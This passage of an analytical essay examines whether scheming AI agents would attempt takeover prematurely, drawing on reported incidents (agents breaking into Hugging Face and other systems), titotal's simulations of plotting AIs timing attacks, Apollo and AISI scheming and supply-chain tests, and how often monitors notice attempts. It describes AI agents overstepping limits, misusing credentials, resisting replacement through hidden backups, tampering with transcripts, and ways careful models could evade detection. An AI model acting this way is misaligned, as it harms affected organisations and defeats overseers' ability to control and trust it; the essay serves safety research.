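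The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern. One agent found the way in, a second confirmed it, and hundreds of others left their projects to take part. The attack doesn't prove that the messages made the agents less restrained, because METR had no comparison group of agents working alone. The agents that found the board also usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. Without the board, many might have been willing to attack Hugging Face but unable to.

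The same channel could have spread restraint if the agents had used a different rule. For the attack, they in effect followed the rule "go ahead if anyone finds a way", which leaves the decision to the most eager copy. For the email, the rule was "go ahead unless someone objects", which leaves it to the most cautious copy. If 500 agents read a proposal and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection is over 99%. Under that rule, the agent that refused to join could have stopped the whole attack if it had spoken up and the others had listened.

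Copies with a reason to wait could use messages to wait more reliably. In less than a week, these agents developed vetoes, requests to hold off, and digital signatures that proved who had sent a message. One agent took charge of much of the work without being appointed. The agents could restrain each other, but they seldom saw a reason to.

### Were they just too eager to finish the task?

A rival reading is that the agents had no plan of their own and pursued their task too zealously. OpenAI took this view in its early statements. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

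The details mostly support this reading. The agents wanted to pass a test, and METR found that they tampered with transcripts to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agent that had organized much of the earlier work joined the attack hoping that Hugging Face's systems controlled the test programs. When other agents found no sign of that, it seemed to lose interest. A model seeking lasting power would have had reason to keep the access anyway.

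The attack counts as a deliberate violation, even though the agents acted out of zeal and it was probably not a step toward taking control. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and many knew they were going beyond them. A few gave malicious files harmless-looking descriptions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month after the early statements, called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

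Training may explain much of this behavior. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training as early as May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. METR's review didn't cover how the behavior arose, so nobody outside OpenAI has tested this explanation.

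If the zeal reading is right, the agents had nothing to gain by waiting. An agent that only wants to pass its current test has no later chance once its budget runs out, so h, the risk of waiting, is effectively 100%. If it also wants to help other agents, its aim extends to their runs, but those would also end within days.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred its own researchers from using it. That would be close to the worst outcome for a model with a long-term aim that was waiting for a better chance. Either this model had no such aim, or its copies gave too little weight to the risk of discovery. The first explanation is simpler and fits the agents' written reasoning, although a model hiding an aim might not write it down.

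At least one agent briefly considered keeping a method off the board for a while "to avoid swarm and service patch", apparently because a rush of other agents could lead someone to fix the weakness. METR thinks a fix was unlikely to come soon enough to matter, and the agent was probably protecting only its chance of passing the test. But it recognized that less patient copies could spoil its opportunity, and a patient model would need similar reasoning on a larger scale.

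## Will weaker or less cautious models act first?

The strongest AI model is never the only one in use. Companies keep older models running, rivals release their own, and some developers publish model weights for anyone to download. So even if every copy of the strongest model holds back, a different model might try to misbehave, perhaps with very little chance of success.

The blogger titotal (2024) quantified this argument in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*. The title comes from a video of an online game in which a team spends a long time planning an attack, and one player charges in before anyone is ready. A foolish AI could similarly ruin the plans of more capable ones, because its failed attack would alert people to the danger.

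### A thousand AIs guess how long to prepare

Suppose 1,000 AIs all secretly intend to take over. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of winning, prepares for that long, and then attacks. The right answer is 10 years. The estimates are correct on average, but they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds fall between 8 and 12.

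Most of these AIs would attack at roughly the right time, but the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest estimate, and the other 999 don't affect when that happens. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never close to 10.

An estimate of 3.8 years is 3.1 standard deviations too low. About one estimate in 1,000 is that low, so a group of 1,000 will usually contain about one. The chance that all N estimates are above t years is (1 − F(t))^N, where F(t) is the chance that a single estimate is t or lower. For 1,000 AIs, the lowest estimate is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the truth, or 10 − 2 × 3.24 = 3.5 years. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with each AI judging a date instead of a value.

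The essay repeats the simulation with 10 AIs and with 3. The formula gives these results:

| AIs | Average date of first attack | Chance it comes at least 4 years early | Chance it comes at 10 years or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | Almost 100% | Practically zero |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 21% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 7% | 1 in 8 |

Even three plotters would usually produce a premature first attack, though often by only a year or two.

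A premature attack can still succeed, and the simulation doesn't include how likely that is. Suppose the chance of winning rises steadily from zero to 80% over ten years. An attack at 3.5 years would then succeed 28% of the time. If the chance instead rises with the fourth power of time, with most of the gain near the end, the same attack would succeed about 1% of the time. With ten AIs and a first attack at 6.9 years, the two figures are 55% and 18%. The argument therefore implies a failed attack only if the chance of winning stays low until late in the preparation.

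### When new models keep arriving

titotal also simulated developers releasing models one after another, as they do in reality. Over five years of releases, the preparation an AI needed fell from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the estimates fell from 3 years to 1. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came 1.7 years after the first release, before the best AIs arrived, and the attacker was a median of 7.6 years too early.

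An AI from the first day attacks in year 10 if it correctly estimates how long it needs. An AI from the end of year 5 needs only a year, so it attacks in year 6. The first AI attacks before the later one if it underestimates by more than four years. The chance of that is about 1 in 11.

The essay also describes a case in which a well-prepared AI wins. The AIs are released over 50 years, the preparation needed falls from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation falls from 10 years to 0.1. The early AIs are still far too optimistic, but even their low estimates are long enough for a later AI to overtake them. When titotal shortened the initial preparation to 70 years, the first attack was premature again.

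| Releases spread over | Preparation needed | Standard deviation | First and last AI ready in | Chance the first AI attacks before the last is ready | First attack in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years, falling to 1 | 3 years, falling to 1 | Years 10 and 6 | 1 in 11 | Premature |
| 50 years | 100 years, falling to 1 | 10 years, falling to 0.1 | Years 100 and 51 | 1 in 2 million | Well prepared |
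| 50 years | 70 years, falling to 1 | 10 years, falling to 0.1 | Years 70 and 51 | 1 in 35 | Premature |

A prepared AI would act before weaker ones if AI abilities improve quickly compared with the rate at which early AIs make errors. titotal thinks this is unlikely, and adds that a long period of preparation would give people more time to discover the AIs' plots.

The five-year result also depends on many releases. If preparation time and errors both fall steadily, it takes roughly a thousand separate AIs for the median first attack to come at 1.7 years. With only ten, the median would be close to year 5, not long before the last AI was ready.

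### How much do the assumptions matter?

The simulation treats the AIs' errors as independent. Real models learn from much of the same text, and a false belief in that text could mislead all of them. To account for this, we can split each error into a shared part and a private part, as we did for copies of one model. If 1,000 AIs share half of their error variance, the first attack comes at 5.4 years on average, and its chance of being on time is 1 in 1,001, about the same as for ten independent AIs. If they share 90%, the average is about 8 years and the chance is about 1 in 7, slightly better than for three independent AIs. A thousand similar models may therefore give little more warning than a handful of different ones.

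Each simulated AI also makes one estimate and never revises it. A real one could notice after three years that it was far from ready. If such revisions halved the errors, the average first attack among 1,000 AIs would come at 6.8 years instead of 3.5. But revision may not help much. As titotal points out, an AI could learn many of the relevant facts only through large experiments that would risk exposing it.

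The errors could easily be larger than two years, since people's estimates on similarly hard questions often differ by far more than that. If a typical error is a factor of two in either direction, the lowest of 1,000 estimates would usually be about one year. If a typical error is a factor of ten, the lowest would be about two days.

Finally, the simulation counts every attack, but a weak AI may be unable to do anything that people would recognize as one. If only ten of the 1,000 AIs can carry out a recognizable attack, and this ability is unrelated to their forecasting skill, the first such attack comes at 6.9 years on average. If the worst forecasters are also the least able, which seems likely, it comes later still.

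### Would weaker models scheme at all?

To scheme, a model must understand its situation, have an aim that extends beyond its current task, and see a reason to hide that aim. Perhaps only very capable models will meet all three conditions. If so, weaker models would not start scheming before stronger ones.

The essay argues that general ability doesn't guarantee good judgment. Its example is an upload of the mind of Bob, a bricklayer with a gambling problem who firmly believes that the Earth is flat. The upload could do any job Bob can do, and companies might run huge numbers of copies, but its plan for conquering the world would be hopeless. Someone could also train a language model to believe in a flat Earth, and it might still write good grant applications.

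These examples show that a capable system can be foolish, but not that developers will build foolish systems with hidden long-term aims, which the argument also requires. titotal accepts that the number of early attacks depends on how common such systems are. If training eliminates nearly all malevolent AIs, as some optimists expect, there will be few attacks of this kind, but people will also have many trustworthy AIs to help defend them.

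Both sides of the earlier disagreement about how rationally a model would time its attempt expect some attempts to be premature. Those who think any system with a real chance of winning will reason soundly expect reckless attempts from weaker AIs, which would almost certainly fail. Their opponents expect some of the reckless attempts to come from systems that might win.

### Could a stronger or more cautious AI get there first?

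An extremely fast rise in ability could take an AI from harmless to unstoppable before any weaker one could act. In the five-year example, suppose the preparation needed falls from ten years to one within a year. The last AI is then ready in year 2, and the first AI's chance of acting before it falls from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 260. titotal thinks such a fast rise is very unlikely. If the rise begins only above a certain level of ability, weaker AIs could still attack before any AI reaches that level.

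Stronger AIs might also stop weaker ones from spoiling their plans. A strong AI could report a weak AI's plot to its developers, but that would reveal that AIs plot. It could avoid revealing this by secretly sabotaging the weak AI, though people might discover the sabotage. Or it could let the weak AI go ahead and watch how people respond, to better predict how they would respond to its own plans.

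An agreement among the AIs to hold back would be harder to keep. With thousands of differently trained AIs, the rational ones couldn't be sure that the others were rational too. One irrational AI in ten might be enough to destroy the trust the agreement relied on. An alliance that hunted down reckless AIs would be easier to discover than a single plotter, and its members could gain a lot by betraying it. These arguments are reasonable for a large and varied group of AIs, but they are weaker if two or three similar models do most of the world's AI work.

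An AI that waits until it believes it has a 99.999% chance of winning can badly overestimate its chances and still be likely to win. But nearly all the AIs would have to be that cautious to prevent a premature attack. If the 1,000 AIs in the first simulation each add 6.5 years to their estimates, the average first attack comes on time, although a typical AI plans to wait 16.5 years. If 100 of them don't add the extra years, the first attack comes at about 5 years.

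We have no reason to expect every AI to be so patient. An AI that values victory enormously might act on a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and a weak AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has more reason to hurry than a strong one. A failed attack might also prompt other AIs to act, because they would expect security to tighten. titotal imagines several dozen apparently well-behaved AIs going rogue when news of the first case breaks.

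Attacks by AIs that plan very poorly could be so clumsy that people become less worried about the risk. titotal considers this a danger mainly if few AIs are plotting, because a series of steadily stronger attacks from many of them would be hard to ignore.

### How different are the models in use?

In 2026, agents from several companies did things that nobody had authorized. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had also broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. *Evaluating Whether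 GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters article about a Meta model that hacked another company during testing. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the models that caused harm in Wang and colleagues' simulated accidents.

Anthropic's incidents are the most useful for comparing models because each involved a different one. Anthropic explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The news site CyberScoop reported how each model reacted to signs that its target was real. Opus 4.7 recognized that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but dismissed them, taking a system date in 2026 as proof that it was still in a simulation. The newest of the three, an unreleased test model, stopped once it concluded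 that the target was real.

These three models came from one company and faced the same kind of mistake, but each handled it differently. Three cases are too few to establish how each model usually behaves, but they show that people can't assume one model's restraint will extend to the next.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the variety of AI systems. The best of them trail the best closed models by months, so systems nearly as capable as the strongest soon run on machines their developers don't control. Users can train them further, remove their safeguards or connect them to other tools. Someone who wanted to build an overconfident AI could start with one. An open-weight model might also have less reason to act quickly than a closed one, because its developer can't recall the copies others already have.

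Many capable models already exist that differ in how they treat limits, and some have crossed them. Most of these agents were trying to complete an assigned task, and nobody has shown that any of them was pursuing a secret plan of its own. These incidents are much stronger evidence for titotal's assumption that models vary than for the assumption that many of them are plotting.

### Do weaker models misbehave more?

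Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that misbehavior becomes more common, on average, as models improve. If the weakest models were the most reckless, we would expect the opposite. Apollo, which tests models for deception, gives a model a goal in its instructions, such as advancing renewable energy, and puts it in a situation where deceiving people or undermining their plans would serve that goal. One version of the instructions adds that nothing else matters, while another only states the goal.

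Apollo compared newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with older ones from the same companies. The more capable models schemed more on average in both versions. But the results varied greatly by task, and a more capable model sometimes schemed significantly less on one task and significantly more on another.

The most elaborate attempt came from an early version of Claude Opus 4. To keep a company committed to animal welfare after the model was replaced, it forged a signed legal commitment, made hidden backups and wrote scripts that were supposed to keep restoring its preferred settings. Apollo thinks the plan would probably have failed even in this simple environment, partly because the model had configured the scheduled task incorrectly. The attempt was bold and badly executed, much like the ones titotal expects, even though it came from one of the most capable models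 tested.

When the instructions didn't stress the goal, the released version of Opus 4 schemed about half as often as the early version, though still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. The two versions didn't differ significantly when the instructions did stress the goal. So a developer can substantially change how often a model schemes without replacing it with a weaker or stronger one.

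Apollo warns that its tests don't separate a model's ability to scheme from its willingness. A weak model may behave well only because it doesn't notice that scheming would help. Suppose a weak model notices 5% of its opportunities to scheme and takes 80% of those, so it schemes 4% of the time. A stronger model that notices 60% and takes half of those would scheme 30% of the time. The strongest model notices 95% but takes only 5% of those because it understands the risk, so it schemes just under 5% of the time.

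If real models follow such a curve, Apollo's results could come from the rising part of it. Models would scheme more as they learned to see opportunities, then less once they learned to judge them. The first serious attempts would then come from models of middling ability, which can make a plan but can't tell that it will fail. Nobody has yet shown that the falling part of the curve exists. If the strongest models do start scheming less in tests, they may have become better at judging when to scheme, better aligned, or better at recognizing tests.

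### Why did GPT-6 Astra attack more often than GPT-5.6 Sol?

Souly and colleagues provide a more recent comparison from tests they ran for AISI on OpenAI's models before the release of GPT-6 Astra. In their simulations, an agent's earlier attempts at a difficult hacking challenge have failed, and it seems to have internet access by accident. They wanted to see whether the agent would attempt a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into outside software that the target uses. Another AI simulated every website and person the agent dealt with, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse.

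The instructions named the networks that the agent was allowed to attack, and the public internet wasn't among them. Nobody suggested a supply-chain attack. The researchers used 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. These are the shares of runs in which the model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
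| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The rate rose with each newer model, although GPT-5.5 ran only some of the scenarios. Astra created fake identities, made harmless contributions to win a software maintainer's trust, and argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews.

Astra is also far better at hacking than Sol. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. If weaker models were generally the first to break limits, Sol should have attacked more often than Astra.

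Part of the gap may come from ability, though. To deliver the code, a model first had to open an account, which meant finding a disposable email address and passing a test designed to keep out bots. Many runs ran out of budget at this step. A less skilled model could have been just as willing to attack but reached the last stage less often. The 29.2% and 6.3% therefore measure willingness and skill together, and both figures would probably be higher with more time.

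The models may also have differed in how they read their instructions. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone out of bounds, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", this fell to 4 of 49. The added sentence cut Astra's rate more than sixfold, while the rates of Astra and Sol differ less than fivefold. OpenAI points to similar ambiguity in AISI's July incident, in which the instructions didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet.

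Astra was more careful than the older models in one respect. On the same ten scenarios, it asked the user for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No one was there to answer, and the software always replied with the same automated message telling the agent to continue using its best judgment. Astra treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, in some cases after noting that it was probably automated.

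Astra also wrote more often than the others that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes used this to justify an attack. Souly and colleagues can't say how much of the increase this explains. The stated reason may not have been the real one, since Astra also reported nonexistent errors in the simulation. In one case, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters.

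### When the same model looks better elsewhere

In its safety overview of Astra, however, OpenAI concluded from its own tests that the model was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security firm Socket, reports that reviewers flagged Astra for 34 serious violations and Sol for 73 in a simulation of 54,218 tasks. In one of these violations, Astra took a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

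The two sets of results are compatible if Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary work but worse when it is stuck on a hard problem that it could get around by doing something forbidden. Which model commits more violations overall would then depend on how common such situations are. Taken at face value, the results imply that Astra would commit more violations than Sol if more than about 1 run in 320 resembled AISI's scenarios. This threshold is only a rough guide, because a serious flag is not equivalent to an attempt to deliver malicious code, and OpenAI's filters should block many attacks in normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

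Newer models don't always behave worse in hacking tests either. CyberScoop described the behavior of three Claude models, and only the newest stopped, though that is a single case. The change between the two versions of Opus 4 also suggests that, before release, a developer can strongly affect how well a model keeps within limits. Greater ability gives a model more ways to break a limit, but it doesn't determine how often the model does so.

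That counts against a simple rule that the weakest models act first. But titotal's argument is about whether the worst forecasters act first, and these tests don't settle that. The agents were trying to finish a task and had little to gain by waiting, and the tests didn't measure how accurately they judged their own chances. Astra could be more willing than Sol to break a rule to finish a task and still be better at recognizing when a takeover has no chance of succeeding.

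How early a model acts therefore depends on its caution and judgment as well as its strength. titotal expects the first attack to fail, reasoning that poor forecasters will also be poor attackers. But if caution depends mostly on training, the least cautious model could also be the strongest available, and an early attempt by that model would be more likely to succeed than one by any other.

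## How many attempts would anyone notice?

An attempt can warn people only if someone notices it and understands what it is, which happens with probability d. Over N runs with an attempt rate of p, the average number of sightings is Npd. If people notice or miss each attempt independently, the chance that they see none is about e^(−Npd).

Ten million runs with an attempt rate of one in a million contain about ten attempts. What people see of them depends on d:

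| Chance of noticing each attempt (d) | Average sightings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 30% | 3 | 95% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% |

In the top row, the model makes ten attempts and there is still a 90% chance that nobody sees any of them.

The number of sightings depends on both how often the model attempts misbehavior and how often people notice, so it isn't enough to work out either rate. Five sightings in ten million runs could mean that people caught half of ten attempts or 1% of 500. Similarly, a rise in sightings could come from more attempts or from closer watching.

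Misses may also be correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's monitoring misses every attempt of a certain kind, and a 50% chance that it catches them all. The average d is 50%, but the chance of seeing none of the ten attempts is also 50%, compared with 0.7% if the misses were independent.

### What does d depend on?

The public learns of an attempt only if it leaves a trace and someone examines the trace, recognizes that it isn't an ordinary fault, and reports it. Suppose 90% of attempts leave a trace, people examine 10% of the traces, they recognize half of the attempts they examine, and they report 40% of those. Then d, the chance that the public learns of an attempt, is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.8%. Reporting every recognized attempt would raise it to 4.5%, while examining every trace would raise it to 18%.

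Some attempts leave traces only in the developer's own records. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them. Since no email went out, nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed until the company disclosed the incident on November 18, 2026, a few weeks after it happened. OpenAI suspects the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

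An agent might also act where no one keeps records. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. METR did not report finding one.

An attempt can be hard to recognize even when its effects are obvious. According to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI agents had made unauthorized edits to its sites and sent them millions of automated requests. Wikimedia believes the requests may have contributed to a partial outage in May of Wikidata, its database. Websites often slow down or fail under automated traffic, so an outage alone would give little reason to suspect a misbehaving agent.

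A model's own explanations can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents to see whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught them. These monitors would have missed the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and this persuaded them. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to hide what it did, so a model's justifications for its actions may lower d even if they aren't meant to deceive anyone. Newer monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behavior reliably.

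### What did companies find in their old logs?

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began its first large search, a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in every 23,500 reviewed.

The search was meant to find exactly this kind of incident, but it missed a fourth one. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set of runs with internet access that the review had left out. In one run from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The record had existed for about seven months when Anthropic found it.

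Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that were flagged. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding four out of four is encouraging but doesn't prove much about d. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of catching all four. The people who designed the search also knew what those four looked like. An attempt with no sign of internet access would have been dropped at the first stage, however serious it was. And a model reviewing the work of related models could withhold what it found if it shared their hidden aim, though nothing suggests this happened here.

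The four incidents involved seven runs, about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts in the larger search. That rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than in the first review, although the incidents are almost the same. Most of the additional runs probably gave the model little opportunity to do anything similar, so a rate of sightings means little unless we also know which runs people searched.

OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to an Axios report cited in *AI Round-Up* (2026), a monthly summary by the law firm Fladgate. In these incidents, agents had done things that independent evaluators considered unacceptable, such as bypassing guardrails or evading monitoring.

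Many of those cases may be trivial, but suppose 2,000 are genuine attempts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, lists 44. Even if all 44 came from those 2,000, the catalogue would contain only about 2% of them, so the public's d can be far below the developer's.

### How long does the news take?

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. According to AI Central, the company took 84 days to notify the Australian government. The prime minister made the case public on September 23, which is 84 days after July 1, so the count must start at about the time of the access.

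A total like this combines the time a developer takes to discover an incident with the time it then takes to tell anyone. Another case shows the two separately. On July 18, a model that Anthropic was testing on randomly selected websites sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. CoinGape's *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Sent False Tip to Philadelphia Police* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller ones. The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description on the page, but the page contained no description.

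Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the city nine days later, on October 7. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly after discovery could have shortened only the nine-day delay.

The police received the tip in July, but their spam filter caught it and no investigator read it. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes them calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. So the false tip may have been an unintentional error made while filling in a form.

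Anthropic made the tip public on October 9 along with several milder cases. In two of them, its models had obtained paid data without paying. Models had also used link-shortening services to get around restrictions.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer's part became public | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | September | 8 months |
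| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | June | September 23 | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21 | 8 to 10 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | July 18 | October 9 | 83 days |

The incident that the victim noticed had the shortest delay of the four. Hugging Face had shut out the agents six days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems, according to Hindustan Times. This incident was also by far the largest, which must have made it easier to spot.

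We can't estimate a typical delay from these four cases, because they leave out incidents nobody has found yet. But long delays make it look as if fewer attempts happened in recent months than really did. Suppose that, of the attempts people eventually notice, they notice half within 80 days, half of the rest within the next 80 days, and so on. A count at the end of a month would then include only about 12% of the attempts from that month that people will eventually notice.

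### What do users post in public?

Users sometimes post screenshots when an AI does something alarming. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London used these posts to look for misbehavior without access to any company's logs (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026).

They collected 3.39 million posts published on the social network X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting either scheming or an emotional reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. The paper calls these transcripts, but the model kept many of them only because it couldn't rule them out.

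Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of what looked more like misaligned or covert behavior than an ordinary error, though the evidence could be partial or the behavior minor. The team found 895 posts that scored at least 5. After they removed duplicates and experiments, 698 incidents remained.

Of these, 516 scored exactly 5 and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library, then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. No incident scored 9, and most of the harm was limited or easy to repair.

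Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose by a factor of 1.3. So incidents grew much faster than discussion of the subject.

Some of the 698 incidents are probably false alarms. The team checked the scoring on 52 posts and found that Claude agreed with two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to reveal a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which would produce about 180 false incidents among 183,420 posts.

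Screening found 65 incidents among 31,159 posts in the first month. Even if all of them were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would have been about 1 in 480, ignoring duplicates. At that rate, false alarms would account for at most about 110 of the 319 incidents in the last month, so a constant rate can't explain the rise. An increasing rate might, for example if users began posting more screenshots of long agent logs that are easy to misread.

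If most of the rise is real, it could still have come from people using agents more (N), agents misbehaving more often (p), or users becoming more likely to post good evidence (d). Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all three possibilities, but their data can't separate them. For example, if the number of agent runs tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post an incident, sightings would rise by a factor of 4.8 with no change in how the models behave.

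The rise later slowed. The centre now runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory counted 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. If the observatory counts incidents as the paper did, July's total was close to March's. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an automatically generated summary, adds that deception and misalignment were getting worse. But the Hugging Face disclosures also came in July, and they may have led more users to examine what their agents were doing and post about it.

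The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi objects that the study's language is stronger than its data support. His complaint is fair about the word "scheming", because the study's count of "scheming-related" behavior includes open disobedience. One agent kept deleting a user's emails after several commands to stop. That breaks a clear limit, but it isn't evidence of a hidden long-term aim.

AI Central objects more broadly that news about AI incidents resembles news about plane crashes, because nobody reports the uneventful runs. The numbers support this objection, since the 698 incidents would amount to about one in 200 million runs if people made a billion runs a day during the five months of the study. But that figure is p × d, the attempt rate multiplied by the chance that an attempt is reported. d must be tiny, because a user has to notice the problem, take a screenshot and post it on one particular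 website, so the true attempt rate could be thousands of times higher.

### Do people mostly see the careless attempts?

People are less likely to notice an attempt that a model hides well, so careless attempts will be overrepresented among the ones they see. Suppose a model makes ten attempts. Nine are careful, with a 1% chance each that someone notices, and one is careless, with an 80% chance. On average there are 0.89 sightings, and 90% of them are of the careless attempt. Someone who knew only about the sightings would think the model almost never hides what it does.

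The known cases are consistent with this argument. Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 25 involved both overreach and deception, but only five involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. This could mean that agents don't do such things yet, or that nobody has found the cases where they did.

People are also more likely to notice misbehavior when the model is honest about it afterwards. In at least six of the examples that Shaffer Shane and colleagues list, the model admitted what it had done, often after the user confronted it. One agent pretended to be another company's model for seven hours before it confessed. These admissions are imperfect evidence because a chatbot may also agree with a false accusation. A model waiting for a better opportunity would have good reason not to confess, so confessions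 could stop revealing misbehavior by the models that matter most.

d also won't necessarily stay the same as models improve. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, December 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. If attempts doubled while d fell to a third, sightings would fall by a third, and the models would appear to be behaving better.

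Even a careful model's attempts may be noticed. A model that prefers restraint makes an early attempt only when something has gone wrong, and the same mistake may spoil its concealment. For example, a copy that wrongly concludes that nobody reads the logs has a reason to act now and sees no need to keep the evidence out of them, so its attempt could be as easy to spot as a much weaker model's.

Other mistakes would not affect a copy's ability to hide. For example, a copy might overestimate its chance of winning while knowing that people are watching. It would act too early but still cover its tracks.

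Suppose 30% of a careful model's lapses come from the false belief that nobody is watching, and people notice 80% of those lapses but only 2% of the rest. People would then notice about 25% of all its lapses, far more than the 2% we would expect from the model's skill at hiding. About 94% of the lapses they noticed would involve the false belief. Nobody has measured how often a capable model's lapses come from this belief.

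## What does a seen attempt, or silence, say about the strongest model?

Suppose people catch an AI agent using a password that it had no permission to use. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model has a long-term aim and usually waits, but it lapsed in this run.
- The model has no aim beyond its current task, and it broke a limit to finish that task.
- The model broadly respects limits, but it made a mistake about this one.

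For short, these are a waiting model, a task-driven model and a well-behaved model. Any of them could make the same attempt, so its value as evidence depends on how often each would make it.

### How much does one incident change?

By Bayes' rule, the odds we should give a hypothesis after an incident are the odds we gave it before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing the incident if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

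Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the incident is an agent misusing a password to finish its work:

| Kind of model | Belief before | Chance of seeing such an incident in a year | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| Task-driven | 45% | 90% | 50.6% |
| Well-behaved | 50% | 70% | 43.8% |

The likelihood ratio is only about 1.13, because the incident is nearly as common without a waiting model as with one. A waiting model has had much the same training as the others and has to finish its tasks to seem useful, so it may overreach about as often as a task-driven model.

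A waiting model may also overreach less, since each incident draws attention it would have reason to avoid. If its chance of causing an incident were 50%, seeing one would lower our belief that the model is waiting from 5% to 3.2%. A long run of reckless incidents could therefore be mild evidence against careful restraint, though it would still be bad news about the model.

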